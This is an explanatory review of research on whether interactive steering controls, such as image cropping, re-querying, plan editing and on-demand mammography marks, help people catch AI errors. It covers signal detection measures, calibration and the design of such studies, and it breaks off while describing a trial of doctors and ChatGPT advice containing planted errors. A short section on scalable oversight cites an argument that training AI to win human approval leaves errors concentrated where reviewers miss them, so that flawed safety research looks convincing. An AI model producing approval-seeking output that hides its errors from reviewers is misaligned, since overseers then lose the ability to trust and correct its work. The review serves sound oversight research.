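# Do interactive steering controls help people catch AI mistakes?

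## What are steering controls, and what does it mean to catch an AI mistake?

Many AI systems have steering controls, which let people change what the AI produces or focuses on, rather than only accept or reject its answer. For example, a doctor can crop the image that a diagnostic model analyses, and a programmer can change a coding agent's plan before the agent carries it out. People can steer an AI by refining, filtering, editing or re-querying. Re-querying means asking the AI again about the same case, with the same or a changed question or input. The person using the controls is often also the reviewer, who has to judge whether the AI's output is right. Whether the controls help with that depends a good deal on what counts as a control and what counts as catching a mistake.

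A pathologist grading prostate cancer can use SMILY, a prototype search tool, to find images from past patients that look similar to an image of the current patient's tissue, together with those patients' diagnoses. Cai, Reif and colleagues at Google presented it in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019). Sometimes the matches surprised the pathologists who tried it. One could not see why so many of them showed a particular abnormality, and said, "Now I'm questioning myself." Either the search had given weight to something irrelevant or the pathologist had missed something. To find out which, pathologists cropped out whatever they suspected was misleading the search, then searched again. If the odd matches disappear, the cropped part was probably producing them, but the pathologist still has to decide whether that part was medically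 irrelevant.

### What a control changes

Interfaces differ widely, but most steering controls act on one of five things.

| What the control changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| The input | Crop an image; give one feature more weight |
| The question | Ask again; ask a follow-up |
| The set of results | Filter; sort |
| The intermediate steps | Edit a plan, a rule or an assumption |
| The output itself | Rewrite a sentence or a line of code |

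SMILY has several of these. Cropping changes the input, and so do its sliders for medical concepts such as "fused glands". The software represents each image as a point in a space where similar images lie close together. Moving a slider shifts the patient's image in the direction associated with that concept, and the search returns the images closest to the new point. Pathologists can also filter the matches by diagnosis, or mark a few good matches and ask for more like those. Asking for more amounts to a new question, because the software searches from the average of the marked images and ignores the patient's own image.

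With a language model, users usually change the question through conversation. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a user can challenge a premise, propose a counterexample or ask for a test to run. Controls over intermediate steps are more varied. *Editable XAI* (2026) describes an interface in which a person and an AI edit the same set of decision rules. The person can accept all or part of the AI's edits, and sets how far the new rules may depart from the old ones. In *HiPaper* (2026), a system for sorting through academic papers, the intermediate steps are things like summaries, which participants used to decide what to read and what to ask next.

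Editing the output differs from the other controls because it draws no new response from the AI. When a reviewer changes an input or assumption, the AI responds again, and the new response may reveal something about the first answer. A reviewer who rewrites a sentence because it is wrong has already found the error. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a review of research on people making things with AI, also separates intervening in the AI's process from modifying its output.

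Researchers also use the word "interactive" for interfaces that change only what is on the screen. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 students to check worked solutions to school maths problems. Some read plain text, and others used redesigned versions with colour-coding, a summary of the problem and buttons for stepping through the solution. Students judged 73.5% of solutions correctly with plain text and between 80.6% and 85.6% with the redesigned versions. Nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error, so calling every solution wrong would have earned 90%. Students could not alter the solutions, so the experiment has little bearing on steering, though it suggests that a good layout may well help people find errors. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Sokol and Flach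 (2020) complained that in earlier tools "the system is interactive but the explanation is not". Their own system let people ask "What if?" questions and get different explanations back.

Filtering and sorting are borderline cases of steering, since the AI may compute nothing new. They count because they change which outputs reach the reviewer. This can help reviewers catch mistakes, but it can also make them miss some, because nobody will flag a wrong result that the filter hides.

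### Detecting, repairing, trusting, feeling sure

Suppose a reviewer uses one of these controls and comes away satisfied. Several quite different things may have happened.

Error detection means correctly judging that a wrong output is wrong, and repair means replacing it with a right one. People can do either without the other. A doctor may see that a suggested diagnosis cannot be right but have no better one to offer. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question twice may get a wrong answer and then a right one, and keep the second because it reads better, without noticing that the first was wrong. Locating the fault falls between detection and repair. Zhou's students also had to name the faulty step, and on that task the gap between plain text and the best redesign was wider, at 66.1% against 85.2%.

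Trust is an attitude towards the system, while confidence here means how sure people are of their own decision. A pathologist can distrust a search tool, ignore it, and be certain of the grade they assign. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and concluded that high trust or confidence does not show that people rely on the AI in the right cases. People may also distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. The most common measure in those experiments, used in 16 of them, was the accuracy of the final decision, which is also an imperfect measure.

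The concern is overreliance, which means accepting AI outputs that are wrong. A programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole has overrelied, even if they report little trust in AI on a questionnaire. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace the idea to older research on automation, which called it "misuse" and paired it with "disuse", the failure to use a machine that would have helped. They describe overreliance as typically unintentional. Language models' fluent, confident prose and tendency to agree with the user make overreliance more likely, and a reviewer short of time may accept an answer without checking it.

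### Whose mistake was it?

Final accuracy can improve even when a reviewer catches none of the AI's mistakes. For example, if a reviewer working alone gets 80 out of 100 cases right and the AI gets 90 right, the reviewer can gain ten points by following the AI every time. The reviewer would then also accept all ten of the AI's errors.

In that case, the AI corrected the person. This is often valuable, and a hospital might welcome it, but it differs from a person correcting the AI, and an average over all cases mixes the two. They can be partly separated in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, because people decide once on their own, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. If someone starts out wrong and switches after getting correct advice, the AI has corrected a human error. If the advice is wrong and the person still ends up right, they have avoided the AI's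 error, though they may just have been stubborn rather than spotted the flaw.

The distinction also matters for explanations. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations tend to make people trust an AI whether or not it is right, which improves results when the AI is better than the person and harms them when it is worse. On this account, an explanation helps people decide well when it lets them verify the answer. Steering controls could easily follow the same pattern. If a control only makes people more willing to go along with the AI, it will look helpful in any study where the AI is better than the participants.

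### Why this matters for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that a person cannot fully check alone. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), ordinary supervision can fail because an agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or may work outside the reviewer's expertise. Proposed methods try to make the person's job more manageable. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges the arguments. In consultancy, a single model defends one answer while a less capable judge questions it, which makes the judge a reviewer with a re-query control. These methods are still largely confined to research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using them in production.

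A control that raises people's confidence without helping them detect more errors would do particular harm when AI agents do safety research on their own successors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways such research could fail. It might fail to make the next model safe, and the people running it might know this. Or it might look compelling but contain errors that nobody noticed, so that people deploy a dangerous model believing it is safe. People who know the research has failed still have a chance to stop, but extra confidence without better detection makes the second outcome more likely.

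Bowkis and colleagues argue that training an AI to win human approval removes the mistakes that humans notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Researchers also cannot count on later experience to correct mistakes, as it often has in physics, because they may not discover that a safety assessment was too optimistic until after deployment.

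### Testing the AI, or talking oneself round

The hopeful view of steering is that it lets people experiment. Cai and colleagues propose that users can learn about an opaque algorithm by trying out their hunches on it, whereas most work on transparency has them passively receive explanations. Zhang and colleagues set a stricter standard for a test, counting a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI answers. In their example, an AI claims that a conference schedule is free of conflicts, and the organiser picks one of the schedule's *J* requirements at random and compares it with fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, the check finds it with probability at least 1/*J*. With 20 requirements and one of them violated, a single check has a 5% chance of finding the problem, and ten different checks have a 50% chance. Asking the AI to clarify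 how it built the schedule may help the organiser decide what to check next, but it has no guaranteed chance of finding a conflict, so it adds no evidence. Many ordinary follow-up questions also fail to meet this standard.

One worry is that people will steer towards what they already believe, a risk Cai and colleagues raise themselves. Some of their pathologists were reassured by seeing more and more matches in the category they favoured, which is weak evidence if they had been picking out images of that category and asking for more. One feared putting too much of their own interpretation into the sliders, "hoping to get that response back". *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) similarly warns that people might keep adjusting counterfactual explanations, which state how the input would have to differ for the AI to give another answer, until they fit their preconceptions. This is a conjecture,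 and the paper calls for research on it.

Confidence might also rise because people like having a say. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which even a little control made people less reluctant to use an algorithm they knew to be flawed. But when people's only role is to correct the system's mistakes, they may come to underrate its accuracy and trust it less. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a review of 48 studies of interactive explanations, found that they improved the joint performance of person and AI but took longer, with conflicting results on overconfidence. Because joint performance mixes the two sorts of error, the review does not decide between the hopeful view and the worried one.

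Both views assume that the reviewer will use the control. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, three quarters said they check AI output at least sometimes, often by comparing it with other sources, and 11% said they check when something looks suspicious, absurd or at odds with what they know. Kelley and colleagues note that people who check when something looks wrong will miss the errors that are hard to spot. The pathologist had a reason to crop the image and search again because the matches were puzzling, but would have had no such reason if the matches had been wrong but plausible.

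## How can a study tell better error detection from higher confidence?

To learn whether people catch plausible mistakes, researchers need to know in advance which outputs are wrong. They can use cases with established answers or plant errors themselves. Each judgement then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the output was correct and whether the reviewer accepted it.

| | Reviewer flags the output | Reviewer accepts the output |
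|---|---|---|
| **AI is wrong** | Caught error | Missed error |
| **AI is right** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs they flag. A study needs to measure both, because a reviewer who flags everything has a detection rate of 100% without distinguishing wrong outputs from right ones.

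Many studies instead report overall accuracy, which pools the two rows and so depends mostly on the row with more cases. Overall accuracy can therefore be higher for an interface with which people catch fewer errors. In an invented example, reviewers check the same 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, with interface A or interface B.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
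| Right outputs flagged (of 80) | 8 | 3 |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 85% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 3.75% |

Reviewers using B are one percentage point more accurate than those using A, but they miss 12 errors rather than 8. People who act on the accepted outputs also encounter errors more often with B, where 12 of 89 are wrong (13%), than with A, where 8 of 80 are wrong (10%). Reviewers using A catch four more errors but raise five more false alarms, so A is the better interface whenever a missed error does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a false alarm. Even the detection rate gives a typo and a fatal dose equal weight, and AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that average gains can mask rare but severe failures.

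### Sensitivity and criterion

Interface B may have made people worse at recognising errors, or just less inclined to flag anything. Signal detection theory can separate these two explanations. It assumes that each output seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who flags any output that is suspicious enough to pass some threshold. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the averages of the two groups, and the criterion (c) shows where the threshold sits.

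Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas. Applied to AI errors, they become:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z takes a percentage and finds the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. A c of 0 means the reviewer has no general tendency to accept or reject outputs, and a positive c means they tend to accept them.

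For interface A, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.53 and c is about 0.51. For B, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(3.75%) is −1.78, so d′ is again about 1.53, but c doubles to about 1.02. Reviewers using B can tell wrong outputs from right ones about as well as they could with A, but they need more evidence before they flag an output, so they miss a third of the errors they would have caught with A.

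A steering control that only made people more confident in the AI would probably produce results like B's, with d′ flat and both rates down, while one that helped them recognise errors would raise d′. The distinction also affects the remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has moved, so remedies for failing sensitivity would not help. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue for analysing AI oversight in the same way. They count unfair outputs as errors, though researchers then have to choose a standard of fairness to decide which outputs are wrong. A poorly designed interface or too little time can also stop people from noticing the relevant cues, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), and that would lower d′.

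Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured detection this way in *EduPanel*. They built an AI judge for teaching videos, replaced some of its scores with planted errors, and asked 12 experts how far they agreed with each score. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts use the judge critically. That is fair, but the experts still missed more than half of the planted errors.

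d′ is independent of the criterion, c, only if suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for both groups of outputs, and nobody can check this from yes-or-no answers. A small change in d′ may therefore mean little when c moves a lot. Ratings help because researchers can use them to compute the area under the curve, which measures sensitivity across every possible threshold. Dong and colleagues did this with the EduPanel experts' five-point ratings and got 0.77, so an expert who saw one planted error and one correct score side by side would pick out the error about 77% of the time.

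In a small sample, a reviewer may raise no false alarms, which makes z minus infinity and leaves d′ without a usable value. One common fix adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of outputs in each row, so 0 flags out of 80 becomes 0.5 out of 81. Readers also need to check what the sign of c means in each paper. Some papers leave out the minus sign in the formula, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats correct advice as the thing to detect, so a negative c there means the reviewer leans towards accepting.

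### Measuring confidence

d′ and c come from what reviewers do, and say nothing about how sure they feel. For that, researchers usually ask for a probability with each judgement. A reviewer is well calibrated if, among the judgements they call 90% certain, about 90% are right. Average confidence minus the share of correct judgements gives a simple measure of overconfidence. Expected calibration error is finer: it sorts judgements into bands by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bands.

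These averages can mislead in the same way as overall accuracy. Suppose reviewers say they are 90% sure of every judgement with either interface. They are overconfident by 6 points with A and by 5 with B, so B looks slightly better. On the wrong outputs alone, they are overconfident by 30 points with A and by 50 with B. Some overconfidence is unavoidable there because reviewers do not know which outputs are wrong, but the relevant measure is the difference between the interfaces.

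Confidence can also be well calibrated but uninformative. Someone who is 85% sure of every judgement and right 85% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't show which judgements to check again. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) studies metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence distinguishes correct judgements from mistakes, in AI advisers. In its model, people can do better with a less accurate AI if the AI's confidence is a good guide to when it is right. A study of steering could measure the same quality in reviewers by testing whether, after using the control, they are surer of their correct judgements than of their mistakes.

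More confidence does not always mean more overreliance on AI. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026), people made too little use of the AI's predictions, largely because they overrated their own judgement. A control that made people surer of themselves might lead them to overrule the AI more often, including when it was right.

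Asking people how confident they are can change the result. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), people on a medical labelling platform looked for rare cancerous cells among white blood cells. Those who gave probabilities missed fewer cancerous cells than those who answered yes or no. If only one of two interfaces asks for a probability, a difference in their results may come from that question.

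### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Asking people how much they trust the AI takes less work than planting errors, but a trust rating is one number for the whole system, and detection depends on telling wrong outputs from correct ones. A reviewer who loses trust may flag more outputs, both correct and wrong, which shifts the criterion but could leave d′ unchanged.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) collected both kinds of data. In their first experiment, 175 students classified invented tissue samples with help from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. Students who reported more trust in medical AI followed the wrong advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.37, which leaves about 86% of the variation unexplained. The students also estimated how often the AI had been wrong. Those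 who had received no information about its accuracy came closest, with an average guess of 22% against a true rate of 17%, yet they followed its wrong advice most often.

People sometimes say they distrust AI but still accept its mistakes. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. Dolan reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026) that the experts were more likely to let an unfairly harsh mark stand when they thought it came from an AI. A questionnaire would have made these experts seem wary of AI's mistakes.

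### The share of wrong outputs

Even with good measures, an experiment's design can determine which interface scores higher. In the invented example, suppose 50 of the 100 outputs are wrong and both detection and false alarm rates stay the same. Accuracy is now 75% with A and 68% with B. B is more accurate only when fewer than about 24% of outputs are wrong, so researchers could make either interface look better by changing the share of wrong outputs.

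In practice the rates change, because people flag less when there is less to find. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when only 10% of the cells were cancerous, even though the researchers had told them the proportion. Adding more reviewers did not help, because a majority vote tends to miss even more targets when each person misses more than half. The same thing probably happens to reviewers of an AI that is usually right, although the students were judging cells, not AI outputs. *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake identity documents, found that the share of fakes shifted the criterion but had no significant effect on d′.

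People are also less motivated to check for errors when errors are rare. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment with 577 people and error rates of 10%, 30% or 50%, in which people used the AI less after seeing more errors. Experiments with high error rates, like the one by Zhou and colleagues in which nine out of ten solutions had an error, are therefore a poor guide to how many errors people will catch when the AI is wrong one time in fifty.

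### What reviewers know about the errors

Participants who know they are hunting for errors will look harder than people at work who have no particular reason to suspect any. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students followed the AI's wrong advice 29% of the time when told nothing about its accuracy, 20% when told it was 80% correct, and 13% when told it was 20% wrong. Only the difference between 29% and 13% was statistically reliable, and only in the second half of the trials with AI help. In a later experiment, people given a general warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it.

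In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), disclaimers on AI-generated information did not substantially reduce people's trust in it, and some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and became more confident. The experiment relied on ratings, so it cannot show whether the disclaimers helped anyone catch an error.

When a study compares two interfaces, the most important requirement is that both groups have the same information. This is hard to achieve because an "edit" or "ask again" button may itself suggest that the output needs work. If the static baseline has no such hint, people with the button might flag more output just because the button made them suspicious.

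The timing and type of errors can also affect how many people catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists saw ten mammograms with correct suggestions from a supposed AI, and then 40 more, of which 12 came with wrong suggestions. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The first ten suggestions were correct in order to establish the AI's credibility, and an early mistake might have made the readers more careful. Planted errors can also bias a result in the opposite direction. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that an expert could verify from the video, and each planted score was at least two points off on a five-point scale, so their 44% may be higher than the rate for subtler mistakes.

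### What the static baseline shows

If people with a steering control catch more errors, it may be because the control helped or because they saw more evidence. Some studies cannot separate the two because they have no proper static baseline. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that one previously reported benefit of an interactive aid for visual search came from comparing it with no aid.

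Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, rewrote the explanations that accompany AI answers. Changing the style did not help raters recognise wrong answers, but adding outside information, for example from a fact-check, did. However, most of their raters were language models, and the students in Zhou's experiment did benefit from a better layout of the same content. A fair static baseline therefore has to match the interactive version in both content and layout.

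Re-querying is hard to compare fairly with a static display because its purpose is to produce new information. One solution is to pair each participant who can re-query with a partner in the static group, who sees the same answers without asking for them. If the partner catches just as many errors, the benefit came from the extra answers, and the designers could show them to everyone automatically.

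### Whether people use the control

People often don't use the controls they are given. Kunar's participants asked to see the computer's marks in only 34% of cases. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers edited 23.1% of the paragraphs an AI had written for them, and warnings that the AI might distort their opinions made no reliable difference.

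Low uptake dilutes whatever the control does:

overall gain = uptake × gain when used

If a control adds 20 percentage points to the detection rate when people use it, and they use it in 34% of cases, the overall gain is 0.34 × 20, or about 7 points. A study could easily miss an effect that small, since finding it takes roughly nine times as many judgements as finding the full 20 points. The researchers might conclude that the control doesn't work, when in fact people seldom use it.

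The formula assumes that an unused control has no effect. Uptake should be measured only on wrong outputs, because correct ones can't add to the detection rate. If people use the control in 34% of all cases but in only 10% of the wrong ones, perhaps because the errors look plausible, the gain shrinks to 2 points.

Analysing only the cases in which people chose to use the control can be misleading. If they mostly use it when they already suspect an error, detection will look high in those cases even if the control contributes nothing. Researchers can avoid this problem by picking at random the cases in which people must use the control. This shows what the control can do when people use it, but researchers still need the overall detection rate to know how many errors it will help people catch when its use is optional.

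## Do doctors catch more errors when they can query or refine a medical AI?

Most medical studies of steering controls compare diagnoses, or the number of cancers found, with and without the controls. They seldom plant errors and count how many of them doctors flag, so their results don't directly show whether doctors caught the AI's mistakes. Doctors tend to like the controls, and in some studies they found more cancers with them, but there is much less evidence that they notice more of the AI's mistakes.

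### Refining an image search

Pathologists using SMILY, the search tool for tissue images, can crop the image, mark good matches or move sliders for medical concepts. The sliders look mysterious but rest on simple arithmetic. SMILY's neural network turns each image into a list of 128 numbers, which work like coordinates. To make a slider for fused glands, Cai and colleagues had two pathologists note which of 100 images showed them. A classifier then found the boundary that best separated images with fused glands from images without, and the direction at right angles to that boundary became the slider's direction. When a pathologist moves the slider to +0.5, SMILY computes:

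new query = old query + 0.5 × concept direction

With two coordinates instead of 128, moving an image at (2, 1) by 0.5 along the concept direction (0.6, 0.8) would give a new query at (2.3, 1.4). SMILY then searches from that point. A negative setting moves the query in the opposite direction.

The controls mostly worked as intended. Pathologists rated how strongly images showed the desired feature on a seven-point scale, without knowing which results came from a refined search. Moving a slider raised the average rating from 2.6 to 5.4, cropping from 2.8 to 5.3, and picking examples from 2.8 to 4.6. But steering could introduce errors. At its maximum setting, the fused-glands slider sometimes returned harmless tissue with small dots that look like heavily fused glands. The extent of fusion helps distinguish grade 3 prostate cancer from grade 4, so a pathologist could have taken these images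 as evidence about the grade. Users found these matches jarring, which suggests that they noticed the error, but they might miss a subtler one.

Cai and colleagues then asked 12 pathologists to assess six prostate images each, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary search that ranks matches in a grid. The researchers chose images that pathologists had previously disagreed about.

| Average rating out of 7 | SMILY | Ordinary search |
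|---|---|---|
| Capability of the system | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Benevolence of the system | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Usefulness of the images found | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Would keep using it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

Capability and benevolence come from a standard questionnaire on trust, where benevolence means roughly that the system seems to act in the user's interests. All 12 pathologists preferred SMILY, but the choice of interface had no significant effect on how accurate their diagnoses were (p = 0.55) or how confident they were in them (p = 0.7).

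With only 36 diagnoses per interface, the study could easily have missed a real difference in either direction, and Cai and colleagues say that detecting a subtle one would take a full clinical trial. The pathologists may have been right to trust SMILY more, since it helped them find more useful images with less effort. But their trust rose a good deal without any sign that their diagnoses improved, and they didn't become more confident in their own decisions.

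Even a larger study of accuracy would reveal little about error detection. SMILY does not propose a diagnosis, so its mistakes are irrelevant matches, and Cai and colleagues did not count how many of these the pathologists recognised. The comparison with ordinary search also does not isolate the effect of the steering controls, because only SMILY had a chart showing how close each match was to the patient's image.

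The best sign that steering helped with errors is that pathologists cropped out suspect features and searched again when the matches looked odd. One wanted to crop out a second gland to test a theory about what the algorithm was picking up. This is a sensible approach, but Cai and colleagues do not report how often such tests led to the right conclusion.

Over time, some pathologists began to crop out troublesome areas before seeing any unexpected matches. This saves effort, but an unexpected match can be the first sign that a pathologist has overlooked something, and pathologists who crop the area out in advance won't see that match.

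Cai and colleagues found no evidence that SMILY made decisions worse, but they warn that users may steer towards what they already believe (confirmation bias) or think the results are improving when they are not. Users who refined by example were sometimes unsure whether the matches were getting better, and each round took them a median of 86 seconds, compared with 15 seconds with the sliders. They suggest, but did not test, having the software point out refinements a user has not tried, or alert users when a refinement strengthens the case for a diagnosis they are not considering.

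Doctors will not do much of this checking if it takes too long. In Gu, Huang and colleagues' *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists* (2021), eight pathologists tried a tool that learns from labels they add as they work. Gu and colleagues concluded that designers must weigh the benefit of AI guidance against the extra work it creates for busy doctors.

### Asking for a second opinion on a mammogram

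Studies of breast screening give firmer numbers. Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a mammogram that may contain a cancer. Traditionally, all the marks appear at once. In an on-demand version, they stay hidden until the reader makes a simple query by clicking on a spot. If the software has flagged that spot, it shows the mark and a score for how suspicious the area looks.

In this research, a miss is a cancer the reader overlooks, and a false alarm is a healthy mammogram, or a healthy area of one, that the reader reports as suspicious. Neither is the same as missing an AI error. The software errs when it leaves a cancer unmarked or marks healthy tissue, and a reader catches these errors by finding the cancer or dismissing the mark.

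In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (Samulski, Hupse and colleagues, 2010), four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists read 120 cases with and without software that marked suspicious areas only on request. Forty of the cases contained a cancer that the original screening had missed. At false alarm rates below 10%, readers found an average of 25.1% of the cancers on their own and 34.8% with the marks. They took about 85 seconds per case either way. But no group saw the marks automatically, so the whole gain could have come from the information in the marks rather than from readers being able to request them.

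*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) later compared on-demand marks with automatic prompts. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 mammograms twice, once with each kind of help. The study measured the partial area under the curve, which is roughly the average share of cancers that readers located at false alarm rates between 0 and 20%. It was 0.57 without help and 0.62 with on-demand marks, while automatic prompts made no difference.

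The p-value that Hupse and colleagues give, 0.009, compares on-demand marks with no help, so it doesn't show that on-demand marks beat prompts. One aid can significantly beat unaided reading while another doesn't, even when the two don't differ significantly from each other. Hupse and colleagues cautiously conclude that on-demand marks "may be more effective". Also, readers in their experiment switched the prompts on only after recording their findings.

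On-demand marks may help readers decide whether to report a spot that already looks odd to them, because clicking on it shows whether the software also marks it as suspicious. Prompts are meant to draw attention to spots the reader has overlooked, but on-demand marks cannot alert readers to a cancer they never click on. If a reader clicks on a real cancer and no mark appears, its absence may reassure them. The average scores in both experiments combine cases in which the software was right with cases in which it was wrong, so they do not show how well readers did when it was wrong.

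### Optional marks, automatic marks and judging first

Kunar compared optional and automatic marks directly. Cancer appeared in 10% of Kunar's mammograms, compared with 40% (80 of 200) in the study by Hupse and colleagues and typically under 1% in real screening.

The readers were students without medical training, who practised spotting cancers first. In each condition they judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer that Kunar had edited into the image. Kunar also placed the marks, which were red boxes. A box surrounded the cancer in 60 of the 100 images, was in the wrong place in 20, and was absent in 20. A quarter of the 900 healthy images also had a box, so only about one box in five contained a cancer.

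With automatic marks, the box appeared with the mammogram. With optional marks, students judged the mammogram alone and could then ask to see any box and judge again. A second experiment replaced the optional marks with a fixed order. Students judged the mammogram first, then always saw any box before giving a final answer.

| | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: automatic marks | 26% | 30% |
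| Experiment 1: optional marks | 32% | 17% |
| Experiment 2: automatic marks | 29% | No significant difference |
| Experiment 2: judge first, then always see marks | 21% | No significant difference |

Students with optional marks missed more cancers but raised far fewer false alarms, probably in large part because they asked for the marks in only 34% of trials and so saw fewer correct marks and fewer false ones. They also did not seem to know when they needed help, since they checked about 40% of the images with a cancer and 35% of those without, a difference that was not significant.

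Kunar found no overall difference in d′ between optional and automatic marks, so letting students choose when to see the marks did not make them measurably better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. The results for c, which measures how much evidence students wanted before reporting a cancer, are harder to understand. Students had a lower c with optional marks, meaning that they wanted less evidence, but they also had more misses and fewer false alarms, which would normally mean that they wanted more.

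The second experiment has a similar problem. When students judged first, c was again lower and d′ was unchanged. A lower c could explain why they missed fewer cancers, but they should then also have raised more false alarms, and they did not. Kunar calls these results "puzzling" and suggests that the trials with misplaced boxes, where d′ was slightly higher, may explain them. Averaging may also contribute, because d′ and c are not linearly related to misses and false alarms. The difference in c was only borderline significant in both experiments, so it is weak evidence.

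#### When the mark was wrong

Making the marks optional did not clearly help students catch errors in the marks. When the box was in the wrong place or missing, students missed about as many cancers with optional marks as with automatic ones, and the small differences were not statistically significant.

Students raised more false alarms when they asked for the marks and saw a box on a healthy image than when the boxes appeared automatically. They may have asked about images that already worried them, so this difference doesn't show that people trust advice more when they have requested it.

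When the box was in the wrong place, students missed clearly fewer cancers if they judged the image before seeing the box than if it appeared at the start. A box that appears at the start may draw the eye away from a cancer elsewhere, whereas a student who has already found the cancer can ignore it. Judging first made no significant difference when the software left the cancer unmarked. When the box was right, students who judged first missed more cancers (11%, against 6% with automatic marks), perhaps because some stuck to their first answer.

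However, students only had to say whether there was a cancer, not where it was. A student who believed a misplaced box and answered "cancer" got the trial right by accepting the software's mistake. Students also spent only about half a second on the second look, compared with 1.25 seconds on the first, and Kunar thinks they probably trusted the software to have found something they had missed. If trust were the only explanation, they should also have raised more false alarms when a box appeared on a healthy image, but they did not. Kunar recommends that future studies ask people to click on the cancer, which would show how much of the benefit came from actually finding it.

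Kunar also reports that students who judged first missed 21% of cancers, while those with optional marks missed 32%. This comparison is weaker because the two groups were in different experiments. Many responses in the first experiment were implausibly fast, so Kunar encouraged students in the second to take their time.

Judging first may make people search less carefully, because they know the software will mark the image afterwards. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than they did when no marks would follow. Kunar still recommends judging first as the default, and US regulators already require readers to use these aids that way.

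Wrong suggestions can mislead even trained radiologists, though probably less easily than students. In the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell even more among inexperienced readers.

### Doctors questioning a chatbot

Doctors have much more freedom with a chatbot than with a box on an image. They can ask it to justify a diagnosis, or they can point out a test result that doesn't fit. Most trials score the doctors' final answers but don't measure how their questions affected those answers.

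A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. According to *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the errors were subtle but trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

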